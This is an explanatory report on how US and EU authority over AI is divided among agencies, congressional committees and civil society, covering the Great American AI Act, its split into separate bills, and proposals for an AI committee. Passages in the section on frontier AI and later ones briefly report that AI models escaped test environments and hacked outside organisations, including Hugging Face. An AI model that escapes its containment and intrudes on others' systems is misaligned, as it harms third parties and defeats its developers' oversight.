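# Who regulates AI: how committees, consumer and privacy agencies and civil society groups divide authority, and what that does to new frontier AI institutions

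## What authority over AI consists of and who holds it

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, rules and official decisions that govern how companies and public bodies build, sell and use AI systems. Few governments have given the task to a single regulator. Most began with the agencies they already had, which act on AI under laws written for other purposes, such as consumer protection, privacy or civil rights. Leaving AI to the existing regulators of finance, medicine and other fields is called the sectoral approach. The European Union went further in 2024 by passing a statute on AI itself, the AI Act, but it kept its older laws in force. A body's jurisdiction is its right to act on a subject, and its mandate is the tasks and powers that a statute, rule or order gives it. Overlap occurs when two or more bodies hold authority over the same system, company or conduct.

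Existing regulators mostly deal with uses of AI. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, fits their mandates less well because a single model has thousands of uses. Some governments have therefore created, or tried to create, public bodies specifically to test or oversee such models, but other bodies already hold most of the powers over AI.

### Five powers under one name

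A call to "regulate AI" may refer to any of five powers: making law, writing detailed rules, investigating and punishing, testing models, and setting technical standards.

Legislatures make law. In the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree to them. In the United States, Congress shares this power with the fifty state legislatures, and a bill in Congress goes first to the committees that cover its subjects. Congress can also take authority away from the states by overriding their laws, which is called preemption. In a non-binding request in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to bar the states from regulating AI development while leaving them their consumer protection powers, according to the law firm Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026).

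Statutes usually leave a good deal undefined, and an agency or official then fills in the details. Colorado's new law on automated decision tools, which covers hiring, applies to tools that materially influence a decision, but the state's attorney general had to decide how much influence counts. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the attorney general proposed rules in August 2026, redrafted them in October after public comment and held a hearing the same month. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that the final rules can cover a ranking that a hiring manager merely looks at before deciding. An employer could not have learned from the statute alone that a human signature does not take the process outside the law.

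Enforcement is the power to investigate and fine. Those who hold it include the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in the EU, data protection authorities (independent public bodies that enforce privacy law) and market surveillance authorities (national bodies that check products, including AI systems, against EU rules). The European Commission's AI Office enforces parts of the AI Act and may inspect companies remotely or on site. Legislators can also divide enforcement between offices. According to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general seeks the penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), so the office that first learns of an incident cannot punish anyone for it.

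Responsibility for testing is divided among more bodies. The AI Act puts much of it on developers. *Article 55*, in RGPD's edition, requires the makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, and document the results. For some high-risk systems, an accredited outside assessor, called a notified body, does the checking. Governments also run testing centres. The American one is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and had been renamed CAISSI by November 2026. A body that only tests can find a danger but has to rely on another body to order a fix.

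Standards come from technical organisations whose members are largely industry experts. The need for standards has delayed part of an EU law, although setting them looks like the weakest of the five powers. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers, so companies wait for the standards. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, require the Commission to request further standards from the European standards organisations "without undue delay" (Council of the EU, 2026). They also postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 so that the necessary standards and support measures would be ready, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains.

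### One chatbot under many mandates

Older mandates cover conduct or harm, such as a seller deceiving a customer or an employer rejecting an applicant for an illegal reason, and few cover a particular kind of software. A chatbot that can do almost anything with text will therefore fall under almost any mandate whose subject can involve text.

Suppose a company trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it. The chatbot falsely tells one user that a named man has been convicted of fraud. An employer uses it to rank four hundred job applications. It helps a third customer write code to break into a hospital's network.

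| What the chatbot did | Who could act in the United States | Who could act in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Gave false information about a named man | The FTC, under its ban on unfair or deceptive practices (FTC Act, section 5); the man himself, under state defamation law; in California the state privacy agency, under a right to correct personal data | The national data protection authority, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate |
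| Ranked job applicants | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the statutes on age and disability discrimination; rejected applicants, under the same statutes; Colorado's attorney general, under the state's automated-decision law from 1 January 2027 | The AI Office (for the chatbot's maker) and the national market surveillance authority (for the employer), under the AI Act from 2 December 2027; equality bodies, under discrimination law; the data protection authority, under the GDPR |
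| Helped with a cyberattack | Federal prosecutors, against the attacker, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; California's attorney general, against a frontier developer that breaches its duties under SB 53 | The AI Office, against the model's maker, under Article 55 of the AI Act; national prosecutors, against the attacker |

The table lists who could act, but some of these bodies have less authority than it suggests. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so to act on the false conviction, the FTC would have to show deception or unfairness towards consumers. The man the chatbot described may never have used it, so his own lawsuit is probably the more direct route. European privacy law protects the person the data is about, whether or not he is a customer, which is one reason data protection authorities could act against chatbots early.

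Title VII and its companion statutes apply to automated hiring decisions "right now, in every state, without any AI-specific statute", according to The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026), provided the employer has at least 15 employees (20 for age discrimination). The EEOC, which enforces these laws, withdrew its guidance on the subject in 2025. The law firm Seyfarth reports in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the agency had never brought an AI case of its own, though it filed a brief supporting the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over screening software. Seyfarth now tells employers that they need not expect the agency to pursue disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it screens out a protected group. Private plaintiffs and states can still bring such claims.

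In the EU, two authorities can share supervision of one hiring tool. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model, including when the chatbot is used for hiring. This exclusive authority extends to an employer using the chatbot only if the employer belongs to the same corporate group as the maker. Otherwise, the national authority supervises the employer. Equality bodies and data protection authorities may obtain the documentation that the AI Act requires. If it does not settle whether someone's rights were breached, *Article 77* lets them ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

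The cyberattack has the least coverage of any case in the table. Prosecutors in both places can pursue the attacker under criminal laws that long predate chatbots. Only the two statutes written for frontier models address the developer's precautions, and California's may not apply here. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the attack causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No federal body in the table has a mandate to consider whether the developer should have released the model.

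### What civil society groups hold

Civil society groups are non-governmental organisations that act for a public cause. Those active in AI policy mostly work on privacy, consumer protection or civil liberties. They hold none of the five powers, but they have rights to be heard by the bodies that hold them.

Filing a complaint takes the least effort. Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant apparently need not show a personal stake, according to Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?*. The authority need only take the complaint into account. The GDPR gives people more rights, since they can appoint a non-profit body to complain on their behalf and can go to court if the authority does not deal with the complaint.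 In the United States, anyone may ask the FTC to investigate a company, but the FTC may ignore the request.

Lawsuits are harder to ignore, but to bring one a group usually needs somebody who has been harmed. In January 2026 the nonprofit Towards Justice and Jenny Yang, a former head of the EEOC, brought a class action against Eightfold AI, which makes recruitment software. According to Whiteford's *Employment Law Update*, the plaintiffs allege that the company collected data on more than a billion workers, scored applicants from zero to five and discarded the low scorers before any human saw them. They object that the scoring was secret, not that it was biased, and they are suing under the 1970 Fair Credit Reporting Act. If a court accepts their argument, that law will apply to hiring algorithms without any legislature having voted to extend it.

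Groups also testify before legislative committees and comment on draft rules. Colorado's attorney general rewrote part of the state's rules after such comments. This influence depends on officials who are willing to listen or a procedure that requires them to.

### The case for and against overlap

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes four ways that American agencies share authority. It avoids the usual word "redundancy" because agencies with neighbouring mandates seldom do exactly the same thing. Sometimes two agencies do share one function, as the FTC and the Justice Department do in antitrust. More often, each handles part of a larger job. Fifteen federal agencies have roles in food safety, with the Agriculture Department responsible for meat and poultry and the Food and Drug Administration for most other food. In other cases, agencies with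 very different missions must cooperate on one task, such as patrolling a border that runs through national parks. Finally, some projects need the consent of every agency involved, which gives each a veto. Authority over chatbots looks most like authority over food safety, except that the agencies divide up the conduct of a single product rather than different products.

Some of this overlap is deliberate. Committees in Congress want the agencies they oversee to have a share of any new authority, and lawmakers who disagree may compromise by empowering two agencies with different leanings. Other overlaps arise by accident. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, it gave the Environmental Protection Agency authority over those emissions from cars, which overlaps with the highway safety agency's authority over fuel economy. The Congress that wrote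 the Act arguably had not foreseen this. Most overlaps over AI are probably accidental too. For example, Title VII can apply to software that ranks job applicants, though nobody who voted for it in 1964 had such software in mind.

One argument against overlap is that agencies duplicate work and spend time on disputes over jurisdiction, while companies pay to comply with several sets of rules, which can conflict. For example, checking a hiring tool for racial bias may require data on applicants' race, which privacy law bars companies from handling without special justification. The EU needed legislation to ease this conflict, and its Digital Omnibus now permits the processing of personal data where it is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. Gaps in oversight may be a worse problem. Five federal agencies shared American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, yet some financial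 firms that were not banks were regulated by none of them. Shared responsibility also lets each agency do little and blame the others.

Freeman and Rossi's first argument for overlapping authority is that one agency can catch what another misses. If the offshore drilling regulator neglects its safety rules, a Coast Guard inspection may still find the dangerous rig. Several agencies also bring several kinds of expertise. They may also be harder for an industry to capture, or bring under its control, since lobbyists have to win over more than one of them. Freeman and Rossi concede that this last benefit has limits. Where every agency holds a veto, capturing one is enough to block action, and in some accounts of the 2008 financial crisis, banks went to friendly regulators for protection from stricter ones.

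They propose coordination instead, through duties to consult, signed agreements and joint rules, and argue that merging agencies often just turns disputes between agencies into disputes within one. They support this with examples, not measured outcomes, and much depends on whether agencies coordinate when nobody makes them. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a later study, cites findings that the average American law delegates to almost three executive agencies and that most policymaking between agencies is voluntary. Hiring software gives some support to the argument that overlapping authority acts as insurance, because private plaintiffs and states such as Colorado remained after the EEOC stepped back. But that insurance requires at least two bodies with a mandate over the same danger.

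### Why frontier AI strains the division

Legislators define frontier AI by the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, because they can write a number into a statute and a developer knows it in advance. California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU's AI Act does not use the word "frontier". It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a threshold that the European Commission is reviewing. A model between the two thresholds faces Europe's strictest duties for general-purpose models but is not a frontier model in California.

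Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. California's legislators acknowledged this in the findings attached to SB 53, where they wrote that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and may then need a further law. The AGORA database reproduces the findings in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Neither statute limits the risk to a particular industry. The definition of systemic risk printed with *Article 55* covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". California's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. A medical regulator can examine a model that a company sells as a diagnostic device, and the EEOC can examine one that screens applicants, but neither has a reason or the staff to find out whether the same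 model could plan an attack on a power grid. If each regulator tried, they would all test the same model for the same thing, duplicating costs in the way critics of overlap complain about.

Timing adds to the difficulty, because a sectoral agency encounters AI when somebody uses it on a patient or a borrower, and a model can do harm before then. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody had sold those victims a product. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was planning in early December to open formal proceedings, which can end in fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. However, the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026)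 reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. If it does not, the AI Office's mandate over frontier models excludes the testing stage, when these models did their hacking.

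## The Great American AI Act and the committees of Congress

No U.S. federal body has a mandate to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release, and only Congress can give an agency that mandate. A bill normally has to get through a committee before the full House or Senate votes on it, and neither chamber has a committee for AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over parts of it. They then split it into separate bills so that none would need to go through all eight. By early December, none of these bills had become law, and several Democratic senators were asking for a new committee devoted to AI.

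### How committees acquire new subjects

When a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker, who presides over the chamber, refers it to one or more committees. The committees that receive bills on a subject and oversee the agencies concerned are its committees of jurisdiction. In practice the House parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, chooses the committees on the Speaker's behalf. The parliamentarian starts from House Rule X, which lists each standing committee's subjects and was not written with chatbots in mind. Energy and Commerce covers consumer protection and "interstate and foreign commerce generally", among much else. Science, Space, and Technology covers scientific research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.

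A bill with several subjects goes to several committees, with one in the lead and the others considering only the parts within their jurisdiction. The bill Obernolte introduced in February 2026 for a national commission on robotics went to Science as the lead committee and also to Energy and Commerce, Foreign Affairs, and Education and Workforce, according to congress.wiki's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026). Any of the four could delay the bill by not acting on its part. House leaders can bring a bill to a vote without waiting for a committee, but they then have to overrule a chair from their own party.

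In *Turf Wars* (1997), the political scientist David King explains how a committee gains jurisdiction over a subject that no rule mentions. Sometimes the House rewrites Rule X, as it did in 1974. Far more often, the parliamentarian has to choose a committee for a bill that the rule does not clearly cover, and that choice becomes a precedent for the next bill. King compares this to common law, which judges build up case by case, and argues that the formal rewrites mostly recorded what precedent had already settled. An ambitious chair can therefore win a subject before anyone votes on who should have it, by holding hearings, hiring staff who understand the problem, and drafting a bill whose wording ties the new subject to one the committee already handles.

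Which committee gets an AI bill depends largely on which agency the bill puts in charge. A bill that directs the FTC to police AI companies fits Energy and Commerce, which oversees the FTC, while a bill that directs NIST to write guidelines for them fits Science. King's theory fits what happened to AI in 2026 fairly well. It is better at explaining who gets a bill than whether the bill passes, however, and party leaders now write many of the largest bills themselves.

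### The committees with a claim

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes a guide to these claims for congressional staff. The May 2026 edition covers seven House and eight Senate committees. The table draws on that edition, except for the last row, which is based on the general jurisdiction of two committees the guide omits.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee | What the claim rests on |
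|---|---|---|---|
| AI products sold to the public | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | The FTC and its ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
| Research, testing and standards | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | NIST, including CAISI; the National Science Foundation (NSF) |
| Cyberattacks | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its cybersecurity agency |
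| Exports of chips and models | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports |
| Copyright, crime and the courts | Judiciary | Judiciary | The Justice Department; copyright and patent law |
| Military AI | Armed Services | Armed Services | The Defense Department; the annual defence authorisation act |
| Foreign AI and espionage | Intelligence | Intelligence | The CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies |
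| Jobs and schools | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Labour and education law |

The House and Senate divide AI among their committees differently. In the Senate, a single committee oversees both the FTC and NIST, so it could handle most of a frontier AI bill that the House has to split between Energy and Commerce and Science. Export controls belong to Foreign Affairs in the House and to Banking in the Senate. Late in 2026, both chambers wanted to question Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, for inquiries related to China's access to its chips. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that three House panels arranged a joint interview for 1 December. Senate Banking held its own hearing two days later.

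A committee's name can also overstate its authority over AI. House Judiciary has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, but according to the guide, the subcommittee's jurisdiction covers courts, copyright, patents, trademarks and information technology. Its members would have trouble claiming a bill on whether a model can help make a weapon.

### What the June draft contained

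The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposed four titles, on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research. Some sections had only a distant connection to frontier models. One concerned the notice employers must give before mass layoffs, which is a matter for the Education and Workforce Committee. Another would have renewed a 2015 cybersecurity law, and a third dealt with liquid cooling.

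The frontier title borrowed much from California's SB 53, including its computing threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, with the same figures for casualties and damage. Developers would have had to disclose information about their models and submit to audits by licensed private organisations. In return, section 121 would have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models.

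According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), that preemption would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. It would have overridden state rules on what developers do before releasing a model, but not state rules on how people use AI or general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. Trahan's office named two California statutes that it would override, at least in part: AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942, on watermarking AI content. Federal frontier safety laws would have superseded those of California, New York and Illinois.

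DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the lawmakers behind the draft presented uniformity as a main reason for it and argued that a law on AI would last only if both parties wrote it. Neither party rallied behind the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, opposed the preemption, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, issued its *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) on the day of the release, describing the draft as inadequate to "the enormity of the moment".

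The Republican objection was about who should write the bill. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look for AI legislation to Energy and Commerce and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, not to Obernolte. In King's terms, Obernolte and Trahan had written a bill on Guthrie's subject without him. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that both sat on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that handles commerce and trade, but neither held a leadership post on the committee.

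### Splitting the bill

If the draft had been filed as a single bill, it would have needed the cooperation of up to eight committee chairs, any of whom could have delayed it. Saxena reports that its authors therefore divided it into eleven bills, each sent to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and that eleven bills cleared House Science in July. The committee's records show a different count and date. *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, from the House Science Committee Democrats, lists ten bills that the committee "reported favorably", meaning it approved them and sent them to the full House. *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, dates the vote to 25 June. The eleventh may be the bill on frontier safety, which went to another committee a month later.

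Some of the ten bills were introduced before the June draft. The House numbers its bills in order of introduction, and four of the ten have lower numbers than Obernolte's robotics bill of February 2026. Obernolte and Trahan apparently gathered existing proposals into the draft, and the committee then approved them separately. The table follows the bill descriptions in House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* and matches each bill to the closest section of the draft.

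| Bill | What it would do | Closest section of the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act | Give researchers shared access to computing power and data | 423 |
| H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act of 2025 | Fund scholarships and training | 231 |
| H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act | Support AI literacy in schools | 211 |
| H.R. 6461, READ AI Models Act | Develop voluntary templates for documenting models | 123 |
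| H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Research how to detect and label AI-made content | Part of 102 |
| H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws | None clear |
| H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act | Train people to build trustworthy AI | None clear |
| H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Write voluntary guidelines on federal data for training AI | 421 |
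| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Put CAISI on a statutory footing | 102 |
| H.R. 9372, Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Improve how data centres measure energy and water use | None clear |

Almost nothing in the table would impose requirements on AI companies. Most of the work falls to NIST and the NSF, which fund research and publish guidance that companies may ignore, and the Science Committee oversees no agency that could do more. A member who wants a bill to stay in that committee therefore has a reason to keep it voluntary. The bills gave members little to disagree about, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that they approved most of them unanimously. Obernolte's position as chair of the subcommittee responsible for NIST also helped.

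The same meeting showed why chairs value their jurisdiction. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment on how data centres affect nearby communities. She said the majority threatened to pull the data centre bill if she offered it, and she did not. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, answered that members should never assume the committee will consider an amendment just because someone offers it.

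Other parts of the draft overlapped with bills already pending in other committees. Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers had been with the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025, and by late November 2026 the committee had not held a markup, where members amend and vote on a bill.

### Two frontier bills, two committees

The safety provisions returned on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Developers of the most advanced models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill kept a version of the preemption, which would bar states from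 imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covered (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that even this narrower bill was referred to two committees, Energy and Commerce and, in addition, Science, "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker". The part of the June draft that would bind companies ended up with Energy and Commerce, the committee Scalise had preferred, where neither author held a leadership post.

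On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let DHS order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the company at least $500 million the year before. Companies that defy an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. Because the bill gives its powers to DHS, it went to the Homeland Security Committee.

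Two committees therefore held bills on much the same models, and each bill would put a different part of the government in charge, as King's theory predicts. Neither referral was wrong. If both committees had approved their bills, House leaders would have had to reconcile them or choose one.

Both bills followed the breach at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. But the Kill Switch Act might not apply to a repeat, because it covers only incidents outside structured testing, on systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Europe's AI Act may have a similar gap because of its research exemption.

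By mid-September none of the Science bills had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said at a broadband industry conference that Saxena covered. He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December on a single bill recombining the pieces. That week 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

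### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses, so its sponsors have to reintroduce it and the parliamentarian has to refer it to committee again.

The result divided the two authors. Obernolte said in late November that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. Trahan had less reason to hurry. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, making federal law a minimum standard for the states instead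 of a maximum. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models, and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Lieu became chair of the House Democratic caucus, a party leadership post, on 18 November. He wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ended and was drafting another bill, on testing and audits, with its own federal floor. Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump "has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

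The new committee chairs matter as much as the new text. Frank Pallone of New Jersey was the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, which puts him next in line to lead it, and Zoe Lofgren of California is poised to take over Science, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. Both already sat on the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, set it up in December 2025, saying that Republicans had abandoned an earlier bipartisan task force. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Lofgren's office, names Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee as co-chairs, with Lofgren and Pallone joining them because of their committee posts. A party commission cannot approve bills or summon witnesses, but this one promised Jeffries a framework by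 the end of 2026.

At its launch, Pallone rejected "blanket moratoriums" and said Congress should learn from the work of state and local governments. Preemption like that in the June draft would probably be difficult to get through a committee he leads.

### Calls for a committee on AI

The idea of a separate AI committee is older than the bill. The earlier task force, led by Obernolte, drew 24 members from 20 House committees, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). In February 2025 Obernolte said he was pushing for a select committee, which is created for one subject, often temporarily and often without power to approve bills. In Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025), he said existing committees were pushing back because they felt "we want to steal their jurisdiction away", which he denied. The House did not create the committee, and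 16 months later he split his bill among the existing ones.

On 9 September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate's leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI starting in January. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for one too on 24 September. He wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and argued that task forces and working groups had taught members about AI but could not maintain expertise or sustain oversight. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wanted the panel to hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate work across the Senate. He did not say who would sit on it or exactly what its jurisdiction would be.

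The election gave supporters some leverage, because Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader, faced a challenge from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland for the post of majority leader. John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld his endorsement and wrote to both, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggesting a select committee with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace (Hickenlooper, 2026). Schumer had already formed a bipartisan working group, whose closed AI Insight Forums of 2023 led to a report the following year, but Hickenlooper thought too little had followed.

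Van Hollen replied by proposing a joint committee with members from both chambers. He argued that AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate. The joint committee would draft bipartisan legislation while existing committees stepped up their oversight. He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, a body of experts that advised Congress until 1995 (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed a joint committee too, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, but with a narrower focus on the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop more capable ones.

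The Senate can create a select committee for itself by passing a resolution. A joint committee also needs the House's approval, and resistance there was already organised. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, but in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

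Senators who chaired committees, or were expected to, were not enthusiastic either. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired Senate Commerce, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", in an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, said he would "want to see the specifics". Bernie Sanders of Vermont, whom colleagues expected to chair the committee on health, education and labour, said AI had to be a priority whatever form the work took. He supported Van Hollen for leader but did not immediately endorse a new committee.

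Luján and Hickenlooper had already answered Cruz by writing in their letters that the new panel would complement the existing committees. But that settles little, because nobody has said whether the panel could subpoena witnesses, receive bills or question the same companies as the Commerce Committee. Wyden's request for specifics seems to me the sounder response.

Schumer beat Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot on 1 December, according to three unnamed people quoted in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The contest was mainly about Schumer's ten years as leader rather than committees, but it left Van Hollen, the most prominent supporter of a joint committee, without the power to bring one about. Schumer had not yet said where he stood on a joint committee. His spokeswoman had said that he was working on an AI agenda with the incoming heads of the existing committees.

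### What a panel without power over bills could change

Most select committees cannot approve bills. The House and Senate intelligence committees are select committees that can, because the resolutions that created them gave them that power. The old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also had it. Neither Luján nor Hickenlooper explicitly asked for this power.

Without the power to approve bills, an AI panel would not have stopped the parliamentarian from sending the June draft's frontier provisions to Energy and Commerce and its NIST provisions to Science. But the panel could have written the draft with those committees' chairs before anyone introduced it. The House select committee on competition with China, set up in 2023 without that power, worked roughly this way on TikTok. Its chairman and senior Democrat introduced the bill to force a sale of the app in March 2024, Energy and Commerce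 approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and the House passed it within another week. Because Energy and Commerce agreed with the bill, the episode gives little idea of what happens when the committee of jurisdiction disagrees.

A less encouraging precedent is the select committee on global warming that Speaker Nancy Pelosi created in 2007. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce and guarded its jurisdiction, objected, and the panel received no power over bills. It held hearings for four years. The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 still went through Energy and Commerce, and only after Henry Waxman had unseated Dingell as chairman. The change of chairman probably helped the bill more than the hearings. House Republicans closed the panel when they took control in 2011.

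Divided jurisdiction may not have been the main obstacle in 2026. One committee approved the ten Science bills, most of them unanimously, but they still waited months for floor time, which House leaders schedule. The FRONTIER Act had to satisfy only two committees, but its backers disagreed over preemption, which no committee structure can settle. House leaders can also coordinate committees without a new panel. The Speaker can set a deadline for a second committee, as the FRONTIER Act's referral allows, and Obernolte's plan to reunite the pieces before a December vote mainly needed the leadership's support.

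A select committee would help most by giving Congress more expertise and time to study AI. The staff of Energy and Commerce also handle health care and energy policy, and few of them can spend a year on how a laboratory tests its models. A select committee with its own technical staff, and subpoena power if the chamber granted it, could investigate incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. At least one of the bills written in response to that breach would not have covered it, because it began in internal testing. The closest existing body is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a bipartisan group that House members launched in November. Its members plan to look into AI failures through their contacts in industry and government, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to answer.

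King's theory suggests why chairs might resist even a panel that could only hold hearings. Committees have won new subjects through hearings and expert staff, and a panel that spent two years becoming the place where Congress learns about AI would have a good argument for receiving the bills as well. Van Hollen's proposal to revive the Office of Technology Assessment avoids the problem, since an advisory office can supply expertise to every committee without taking bills from any. But Congress has had no such office since 1995, when it stopped funding the original to save money.

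## The US Federal Trade Commission's claim over AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act on AI without waiting for Congress to decide which committee should handle it. It enforces a 1914 statute that bans unfair business conduct in general terms, and since 2021 it has applied that statute to software that recognises faces, writes reviews and gives legal advice. Under new leadership from 2025, the agency gave up part of its claim over AI and then tried to use the same statute against state AI laws. By late 2026 it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress did not amend the relevant wording during this period.

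### The two tests in Section 5

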